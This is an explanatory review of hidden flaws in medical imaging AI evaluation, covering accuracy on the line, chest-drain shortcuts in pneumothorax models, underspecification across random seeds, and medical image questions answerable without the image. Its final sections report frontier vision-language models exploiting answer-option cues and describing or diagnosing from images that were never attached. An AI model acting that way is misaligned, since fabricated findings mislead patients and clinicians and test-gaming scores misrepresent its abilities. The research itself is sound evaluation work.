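|Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(external accuracy)| ≤ ε.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so the step from 84% to 98% is about as large as the step from 50% to 84%. On this scale, the points tend to fall on a straight line.

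The finding was attractive because external data are expensive, and if the line holds, developers can choose between models using the internal test alone. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the finding also suggested developers don't have to sacrifice internal accuracy to gain external accuracy.

The line relating models' internal and external accuracy also seemed to show that harmful shortcuts are rare. A shortcut raises internal accuracy. If it also lowered external accuracy, the models that used it most would have the highest internal accuracy and the lowest external accuracy, and the line would slope downwards. Researchers hardly ever saw that. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) added to the impression by comparing methods designed for unfamiliar data on seven collections of datasets and finding that ordinary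 training, when carefully set up, did as well as any of them.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using four public datasets, and tested them on a fifth. Models with higher internal accuracy generally had higher external accuracy too (the correlation was 0.86), but the team also found large groups of patients for whom higher internal accuracy went with lower external accuracy.

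However, a rising line does not show that models avoid shortcuts. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had deliberately correlated the type of object on the ground with the region of the world. They then tested the models on images without the added correlation. When the training labels were correct, the line still rose, even though every model could have learned the shortcut.

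### When an external test can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which testing on different data reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for this to happen, the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse in the external data, or the cue must become weak enough relative to the noise. A simple model with two features shows why, and how weak the cue must be.

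Let y be +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it, with equal numbers of each. The model sees two quantities:

- a stable feature s = y + noise, such as the cloudiness of the lungs
- an unstable feature u = k·y + noise, such as the visual trace of the portable machine

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. k measures how closely the unstable feature follows the disease. It is 1 at the training hospital, 0 at a hospital where the machine is unrelated to the disease, and negative at a hospital where healthy patients are the ones with portable scans.

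The model reports disease when s + w·u is above zero, and the weight w is its reliance on the shortcut. For a patient with the disease, this sum has an average of 1 + wk and a standard deviation of √(1 + w²). The share of patients whom the model classifies correctly is therefore

accuracy = Φ( (1 + wk) / √(1 + w²) ).

A model that ignores the shortcut has w = 0 and an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1% at every hospital. At the training hospital, where k = 1, accuracy peaks at 92.1% when w = 1, so successful training will produce a model with w close to 1. The table gives the accuracy of three models at the training hospital and at four possible external hospitals.

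| Reliance on the shortcut | Training hospital | External, k = 1 | External, k = 0.5 | External, k = 0 | External, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Some (w = 0.5) | 91.0% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| Full (w = 1) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

At k = 0.5 the shortcut has lost half its strength, but the model that relies on it fully still beats the model that ignores it, so an external test at that hospital would favour the wrong model. The ranking reverses only when (1 + k)/√2 falls below 1, which happens when k is less than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A stronger shortcut has to lose a larger share of its strength before the ranking reverses. If k were 2 at the training hospital, the best weight there would be w = 2, and k would have to fall below about 0.62, which is 31% of its original value.

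More noise can have the same effect as a smaller k. With k still at 1, the fully reliant model drops below 84.1% once the standard deviation of the noise in the unstable feature exceeds √3, about 1.7 times its original value.

The table also accounts for accuracy on the line. When k = 1, the shortcut has carried over and each model has the same accuracy at both hospitals, so all the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever the models rely on. When k is 0 or negative, each gain at the training hospital comes with a loss at the external one, and the line slopes downwards. When k is between 0 and 1, external accuracy first rises with w and then falls, so the pattern depends on which models the researchers trained.

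Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a similar simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performed better than the model with only the causal feature when the features' relation to the outcome stayed the same, but worse when the non-causal relations changed sign. They also note that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a spurious correlation.

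Trained networks behave this way on a well-known set of coloured digits. The task is to classify each digit as low or high, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one group, 80% in a second and only 10% in a third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training and the specialised methods in a standard comparison reached no more than 10.5% on the third group, about what a model would get by using colour alone. Testing on the second group would not have revealed the problem, because colour gives 80% accuracy there, which is higher than shape gives.

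Adding more training sources did not help much unless one of them broke the usual match between colour and label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a wide gap between typical and worst results after adding a group in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, and a much smaller gap when colour mostly disagreed with the label in the added group. By analogy, a developer gains more from adding data from one hospital with an unusual routine than from several with the usual one.

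### Which tests meet the condition

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, the two main collections in the field, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). They found that most still show accuracy on the line, and they call these tests misspecified. By the same criterion, the external chest X-ray test with the correlation of 0.86 is probably misspecified too, at least when researchers score all its patients together.

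*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) offers a reason why so many image tests fail. Their images change in style between sources, such as from photographs to sketches, but a single classifier is best for all of them because a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. Between hospitals, the best use of a cue can change. For example, an X-ray from a portable machine may mean a high risk of pneumonia at one hospital but an average risk at another.

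*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for medicine. It uses different criteria for a good test, the first being that a model trained in the ordinary way does much worse on some groups than on others. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, easily met this criterion. Accuracy varied between its groups with a standard deviation of 31.5 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for a set of photographs with altered backgrounds. CheXpert also separated good methods from bad ones and broadly agreed with similar tests. But Bell and colleagues compare groups within a dataset, so their result doesn't show that a test at a particular external hospital would expose a shortcut.

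A test is poorly suited to exposing a shortcut if the points rise together, but when they don't, the cause may be something other than a shortcut. Sanyal and colleagues found that the satellite models' line sloped downwards when half the training labels were subject to random error and the models had memorised them. They argue that wrong labels together with many irrelevant features can be enough to break the pattern. This could happen with medical images too, because software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports makes errors.

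Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better tests by looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change how the data arise. A single hospital might use smaller events. If it replaced its scanners in a known month, or began to image all patients on some ward in bed, scans from before and after the change would show how a model behaves when that one cue, the scanner or the bedside imaging, no longer predicts disease as it did before.

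### Whether such tests are too harsh

One objection to a test that reverses the cue is that nobody will use a model under these conditions, since no hospital reserves its portable machines for healthy patients. If a cue points the same way at every hospital, the test penalises a model for using sound information, and a developer who removes the cue to pass loses accuracy with no benefit. In the two-feature model, removing the cue lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points at every hospital where k stays at 1.

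In a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt of predictions about income, health insurance and voting, models restricted to causal features consistently did worse in new places than models that used every feature. Machlanski and colleagues reply that the non-causal features in those datasets had hardly shifted, so the study could not show what happens when they shift. They accept, though, that a non-causal cue can be perfectly stable, and that a doctor who predicts an illness from its symptoms is using one, because symptoms do not cause the illness. A shadow on the lung is non-causal in the same sense, and a model should not ignore it.

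A cue that stops being informative is enough to meet the condition, even if it does not reverse. This happens in ordinary use, as on the ward where staff image everyone in bed. It also happens with chest drains, because a doctor inserts one after diagnosing a collapsed lung, while the patients who most need the model have not been diagnosed yet. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, a model that had learned to look for drains might clear these patients because they have none. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the work on misspecified tests, told Stanford HAI that such a model would be "catastrophically wrong in some cases". An external test on another archive full of treated patients would not reveal this failure.

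Some cues are also of little use even where they predict disease. The doctor who ordered a portable scan already knows that the patient was too ill to walk. A model that predicts pneumonia because the scan was portable gives the doctor no new information, even if its predictions are accurate at many hospitals.

A hospital also can't always tell from its incoming scans whether a cue is still safe to use. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of changes that look identical in the data a model receives. One change affects the cue itself, and when it is large, the model does better without the cue. The other affects a variable the model doesn't see, and the model does better with the cue. A method that used the incoming data to decide whether to use the cue couldn't tell the two changes apart, and its error fell between those of always using the cue and never using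 it. Finding out whether the cue is still safe takes labelled cases from the new setting.

How harsh the test should be depends on where the model will be used. A developer who sells only to hospitals with routines like those in the test can reasonably keep the cue, provided the routine becomes a written condition of use. A developer who sells to any hospital needs to find the lowest k among its customers, including individual wards, and test at about that value. A hospital can estimate k for the portable machine by counting portable scans among its patients with and without pneumonia.

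## What an average score hides

Even a test at a well-chosen hospital usually produces a single number, such as an AUROC of 0.87 over all patients. That number can conceal an assumption in two ways. It averages over patients, so good results on a large group can outweigh poor results on a small one. It also describes only one trained model, and the same training procedure could have produced another model with the same score that fails under different conditions.

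### Averaging over patients

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors had already put a chest drain into 80 of them before the X-ray, and the other 20 were still undiagnosed. The model detects 95% of the drained cases and 50% of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

The model misses 14 patients, including 10 of the 20 who need the diagnosis. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, its sensitivity would be 50%.

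A model can have a good average score and still perform badly on a small group. If the model found only 4 of the 20 undrained cases, its overall sensitivity would still be 80%. If its developers raised detection of the drained cases to 100%, overall sensitivity would rise to 90%, but the model would not detect any more of the undiagnosed patients.

This is an example of hidden stratification, in which a good average score conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup of patients. The term comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which traces the problem to broad labels. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. Most datasets don't have a label for every variant because adding them would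 take a great deal of expert time.

Oakden-Rayner (2021) explains in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that common cases dominate the score and that the model also has fewer rare cases to learn from. Serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, so the model may perform worst on the patients at most risk.

A model can do badly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Another model, which sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Radiologists had labelled many of the diseased joints as normal, so the model had learned from wrong labels. Metal implants were much rarer than joint disease, but the model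 reached 0.98 for them, presumably because metal is easy to see.

The researchers doubt the joint disease result matters much to patients, because the condition is seldom urgent. They are far more worried about pneumothorax.

### The chest drain

Their pneumothorax model was a standard network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled which test images showed drains, so the team could score images with and without them separately. The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, the share of the model's alarms that were correct.

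| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had already been treated with a chest drain. The model did worst on the untreated cases. Those patients would benefit most from a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model like this based on its overall result.

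The undrained cases might be harder to see, perhaps because they are smaller, so the comparison does not prove that the model looks for drains. A later study, *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), found no sign in its own data that undrained cases were smaller. It used 2,379 X-rays with a pneumothorax and the same number without. Drains appeared in 74% of the first group and 11% of the second. They were slightly more common among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces (77%) than among the largest (71%).

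On these X-rays, a rule that reported pneumothorax whenever a drain was present would have a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 89% and an AUROC of 0.81. Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models by training a simple classifier on each one's embeddings, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.870 to 0.964. The drain alone could therefore account for most of the weakest models' improvement over chance. After comparing small pneumothoraces with and without a drain, the researchers concluded that the models use the drain as a shortcut.

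Other groups have found the same pattern. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, who saw it in both the original collection and CheXpert.

The drain can also produce a performance gap between groups that seem unrelated to it. Earlier studies found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that drains were not equally common in the two sexes, and that the gap was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced it (p > 0.1). The drain seems to explain much of the gap, though some difference may remain. A developer who compared only men with women would have found the gap but probably misunderstood its cause. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes more generally that clinically important failures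 do not always follow the patient details available to developers.

Labelling the drains helps only if the test includes enough patients without them. If a model detects 10 of 20 cases without a drain, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in such cases runs from about 30% to 70%.

A pneumothorax model can work without depending on drains. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial product trained to report 124 findings, including drains. The test set of 2,557 X-ray studies included 166 with an ordinary pneumothorax, 65 of them without a drain. The AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain.

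The researchers think the detailed labels made the difference, perhaps because a network trained to report drains separately is less likely to confuse them with the disease. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup examined that had no label of its own in training. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since the drop was not significant and a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down. Most of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, though the team also included Oakden-Rayner. The test scans came from the same population as the training scans, so the study does not show how the product performs elsewhere.

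### Searching for the patients behind the average

A radiologist found the drain problem by looking at mistakes and recognising what they had in common. But some subgroups have no feature that a person would recognise. To find these, Salaudeen and colleagues, whose 1,800 chest X-ray models showed accuracy on the line, devised a search method called OODSelect, which needs no information about the patients.

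1. Researchers train many models on the internal data, varying their design and settings, and measure each one's accuracy on the internal test.
2. They run every model on every external image and record the results in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each image. An entry is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. They decide how many images to select. A model's accuracy on any selection is the share of 1s in its row across the selected columns.
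4. An algorithm searches for the selection on which better internal accuracy goes most consistently with worse external accuracy.

Nobody could try every possible selection of thousands of images. The algorithm instead gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and gradually changes the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

corr(internal accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

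The first term is the correlation across models, computed after the same Φ⁻¹ transformation as in accuracy on the line. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the sum of the weights close to S, the chosen number of images.

An invented example with three models and 100 external images shows what the search is looking for.

| Model | Internal test | All 100 external images | 70 of the images | The other 30 |
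|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 59% | 50% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 67% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 75% | 90% | 40% |

Over all 100 images, the models rank the same as on the internal test, so a developer would choose model C, even though it is the worst of the three for the patients in the last 30 images.

Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale. Their correlation of 0.86 between internal and external accuracy covers all 71,433 external chest X-rays. On a selection of 55,000 of them, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The next table shows how the correlation changed with the size of the selection, and compares the search with two simpler ways of choosing images. (It comes from a separate set of results in the same paper, which gives −0.46 at 55,000, with a standard error of 0.14, and 0.85 for the full set.)

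| Images selected | Chosen by the search | Chosen at random | Images that models most often got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The table supports this kind of claim most clearly for smaller selections of images. On 30,000 images, or 42% of the total, the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed. On 55,000, higher-ranked models still tended to do worse, but with many exceptions.

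A correlation also shows the direction of a trend but not its size. Accuracy on the 55,000 images might fall by a fraction of a percentage point from the weakest model to the strongest, while accuracy on the remaining 16,433 rises steeply. A hospital would need the accuracies themselves to judge the risk to its patients.

### Whether such a search always succeeds

An algorithm choosing from 71,433 columns of ones and zeros might be able to find a selection with almost any property. It could pick images that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong, in which case the negative correlation would be an accident of those particular models.

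To guard against this, the researchers tested each selection on models that had played no part in choosing it, where accidental errors would not recur. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Because models with similar designs might still share errors, the researchers also kept whole families of networks apart, for example by using one type only for the search and another only for the test. The negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear.

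The search also finds much smaller selections in some datasets than in others. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 6% of the external images. For microscope images of lymph nodes, the figure was about a quarter at one hospital and 40% at another. If the method could produce a reversal from any matrix, it should have found a larger selection in the first collection.

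Random selections are a weaker check. Those with 5,000 or more chest X-rays always gave a correlation of about 0.85, so using fewer images does not by itself reverse the trend. But no algorithm had optimised these selections, so they can't show what a search would find in pure noise.

Difficult or mislabelled scans alone do not explain the search's results. If every model fails on an image, the image cannot separate good models from bad ones, so the correlation should be near zero. It was near zero for the 1,000 images that models most often got wrong. The correlation fell to about −0.4 when 5,000 to 10,000 such images were selected, but the search reached −0.98 or lower at the same sizes.

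A consistent difference in labelling between hospitals is harder to rule out. Suppose the external hospital labels a certain faint marking as abnormal, and the training hospitals label it as normal. The better a model has learned the training labels, the more often it will be wrong about that marking, even if it uses no shortcut. Models that played no part in the search would make the same error, so testing on them does not rule out a labelling difference.

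The method also does not reveal which cue the models relied on. The selected patients differed from the full set in sex, race, and how often they had medical devices or certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs). Models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest. These findings are clues to follow up, but a doctor could not use them to tell whether a new patient belongs to the selected group.

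When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the external images that looked least like the training images, the correlation often stayed positive, and they never found the reversals that the search had found. Unusual appearance alone therefore does not explain the reversals, and a hospital that checks only whether its scans look familiar could miss the problem.

### Different models with the same score

The 1,800 models differed in design and settings. Models can also come to depend on different cues when the developer changes only the random numbers that the training algorithm starts from.

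A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. The model's two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference.

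Both of the following pairs, for example, give growth of 0.3 per day:

- β = 1.3 and D = 1, with about 3% of the population infected at the peak
- β = 0.35 and D = 20, with about 58% infected at the peak

The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, and no amount of checking against those weeks could show which forecast to believe.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, which leaves far more room for such ambiguity. Suppose that in the training X-rays, cloudy lungs and the marks left by a portable machine each identify pneumonia perfectly. A model could use the lungs, the marks or any mixture of the two and get the same internal score. On a ward where staff X-ray everyone in bed with the portable machine, only the models that use the lungs would still work.

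This differs from the two-feature model described earlier, in which successful training always leads to reliance on the shortcut, so two models trained in the same way share the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues call that shared fault a structural failure. When training is underspecified, a sound model can score as well as a faulty one, so a developer who could tell them apart could choose the sound one without losing internal accuracy.

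To test for underspecification, the researchers trained the same network several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They checked that the resulting models scored nearly the same on the standard test. Then they ran stress tests, which deliberately change one property of the data. If the models' scores spread out on a stress test, the standard test had not determined how the models handle that change.

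One experiment used ten models for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The last stage of training used photographs from the United States and India, and the models differed only in their random starting values for that stage. The standard test had 3,712 images from four types of camera, and the stress test had 287 from a fifth type that was absent from the training data. The models' AUROCs varied more on the stress test than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007).

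On the four familiar cameras, the risks predicted by two of the models matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. On the fifth, one model's predictions matched markedly better than the other's. A clinic with that camera might get reliable risk estimates from one model and misleading ones from the other, and it would have had no reason to prefer either based on the standard test.

The second experiment used ten models that named skin conditions from photographs. This time the stress test measured accuracy separately for each skin type, on a standard scale from light to dark. The models differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, so one training run could by chance produce a model with a larger accuracy gap between skin types than another run would.

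The evidence here is much weaker. Smaller groups vary more by chance, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin types among the images to see how much variation chance would produce. Only type IV, with 798 images, showed more variation than expected (p = 0.03). The other three reported types had p-values between 0.29 and 0.54. With four comparisons, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

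Larger experiments outside medicine provide stronger evidence that the effect exists. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network to recognise everyday objects. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones, so picking the copy with the best standard score would not have reliably identified the most robust one.

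An external test result applies only to the particular model tested. If a developer retrains the model on the same data and reports the same internal score, a hospital still can't assume that the new version will work as well on images from its cameras as the old one did.

### Claims that one model beats another

Random seeds also affect comparisons between methods. Researchers often report that a new method beats an old one by about a percentage point, usually after testing on a few hundred patients or fewer. In 2025 Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of papers on classifying medical images, and 53% of papers on outlining structures in them, had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as better. Their calculation accounted for the limited number of test patients but not for variation between random seeds.

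Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it. For methods that outline structures, the usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1. The uncertainty in the difference between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

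Here s is how much a method's score varies between patients, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of test patients, and δ is how much a method's average score varies between seeds. A larger test shrinks the first term but not the δ terms, because testing one model on more patients doesn't show how another run of the same method would have turned out.

The researchers took typical values from published studies (s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01). With these values, the formula gives the smallest lead, in Dice points out of 100, at which the chance of naming the wrong winner falls to 5%.

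| Test patients | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed, counting seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

No number of patients would be enough to establish a one-point lead after accounting for variation between random seeds, although the lead looks convincing with 1,000 patients if that variation is ignored. Sanchez and colleagues report similar results for classification, where even a lead of 6 percentage points in accuracy is unreliable with fewer than 300 test patients.

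The result depends heavily on δ. In the studies Sanchez and colleagues drew on, δ ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and the test sets contained only 16 to 188 cases. They expect scores to vary less between seeds on larger test sets. If so, the requirements in the last two rows of the table are too high. Developers can also reduce the variation by combining several trained copies into one model. In one classification task, doing so lowered the variation from 0.024 to 0.005.

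The seed terms matter most for claims about methods. A hospital choosing between two finished products has a simpler problem because each product's seed is already fixed. A large enough test on the hospital's own patients can show which product is better for them on average. The hospital would still have to compare the products separately on the patients who matter most, such as those without a chest drain. Sanchez and colleagues suspect that seeds affect scores within such groups more than they affect the overall score.

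## Image tests that can be answered without the image

The models described so far each do one job, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. General chatbots such as GPT, Gemini and Claude can also comment on medical images because they are built on vision-language models, which take in text and images and answer in text. Developers usually test them with exam questions that combine a short written case, one or more images and four or five possible diagnoses. Many of the questions come from quizzes for doctors, such as the Image Challenge in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the Clinical Challenge in *JAMA*.

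The hidden assumption in these tests is that nobody could find the right answers without looking at the images. If that is false, a high score isn't evidence that a model can interpret images. For example, if the written case mentions a fever and a productive cough, "pneumonia" is a good guess even without the X-ray.

### Changing one part of the question

Researchers check whether a question can be answered without its image by changing only one part of the question. For a question with five options whose text says only "What is the diagnosis?", the table compares a model that reads the image with one that ignores it and guesses from the options.

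| Change | Model that reads the image | Model that guesses from the options |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Falls to 20%, or to 0% if it refuses to answer | No change |
| Swap in an image that supports another option, which becomes the right answer | No change | Falls below 20% |
| Shuffle the options | No change | Falls if it relied on their order |
| Replace the wrong options with irrelevant ones | Rises | Falls to about 20% |

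In the last row, the new options come from unrelated questions, so anyone who can see the image can easily rule them out. Without the image, there is no way to rule them out, and any clue in the original set of options is gone. The original options can reveal the answer because question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. A model may also have seen the same options during training, since many of these quizzes are online.

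### Frontier models in 2025

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues applied all four changes to leading models. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions, which have more informative written cases.

The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.1%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. The next table shows GPT-5's results when the researchers also changed the answer options.

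| Options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffled | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced with "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

In the bottom row, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly chance, so its earlier success had depended on the original wrong options. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, as expected of a model that reads images. GPT-5 could evidently both read the images and exploit the wrong options, and the ordinary test score doesn't show how much each contributed.

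"Unknown" would have been a sensible choice without the image, but GPT-5 chose the original right answer more often, as if it had one fewer option. The shuffling result is weaker evidence, because the 5.7-point drop without the image amounts to 10 questions, and the rise with the image, which the researchers say may be chance, amounts to 8.

Gu and colleagues took 40 questions whose answers depended closely on the image and replaced each image with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the new images would have scored below 20%, so both models must have used them at least some of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement images, which came from a web search, may have been harder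 to read.

An image swap that should change a model's answer is easier to interpret alongside one that should not. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's, once with the opposite label for the finding and once with the same label. A perfect reader would change every correct answer in the first case and none in the second. Four systems changed about half of their correct answers when the label was opposite and 18% to 26% when it was the same. Another model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers hardly depended on whether the X-ray showed the finding.

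### What the wording gives away

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for hints to the answers in six sets of medical image questions, totaling 7,706 questions. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% when given the image, question text and answer options, and 54.0% without the image. They averaged 43.8% with the image and options but no question text, and 29.7% with the options alone.

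Length can give away the right answer, because question writers often make it longer and more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues edited 306 questions to remove this difference without changing the right answer, and accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points across a panel of models that included GPT-5.4. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, the models should have chosen the unedited wrong options more often too. But the edits may also have made some wrong answers more plausible, so length may not explain the whole drop.

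The researchers then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such hints. Accuracy without the image was 5.2%, well below chance, presumably because the selection favoured questions that models get wrong without the image. Even with the full input, accuracy was only 26.6%.

### Findings in images that nobody sent

A model that receives a question about a missing image should ask for the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models did this more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence. With no image attached, GPT-5 wrote a full report describing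 a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a supposed brain scan.

The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 did the counting. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared its own two automatic judges with human reviewers and found that both judges overestimated how often models invent images.

The findings that models invent also tend to indicate disease. For each of five kinds of image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times, with a note falsely stating that an image was attached. The model diagnosed a disease much more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive such a diagnosis.

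Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests, three of them medical, with and without images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would score about 50%, keeping 71% of its accuracy.

Subtracting the score expected from guessing gives a fairer measure of how much of a model's performance remains without images. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 expert-level questions with five options each, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept (43.9 − 20)/(65.5 − 20), or 52%, of its advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, and kept 31%.

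The wording of the control also affects scores. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in most categories than when they left the image out without comment. Test designers often ask models to guess in this way to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same test, it beat every leading image-and-text model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions therefore contain strong textual patterns, but the leading models may not use them, since they had no comparable training on that test.

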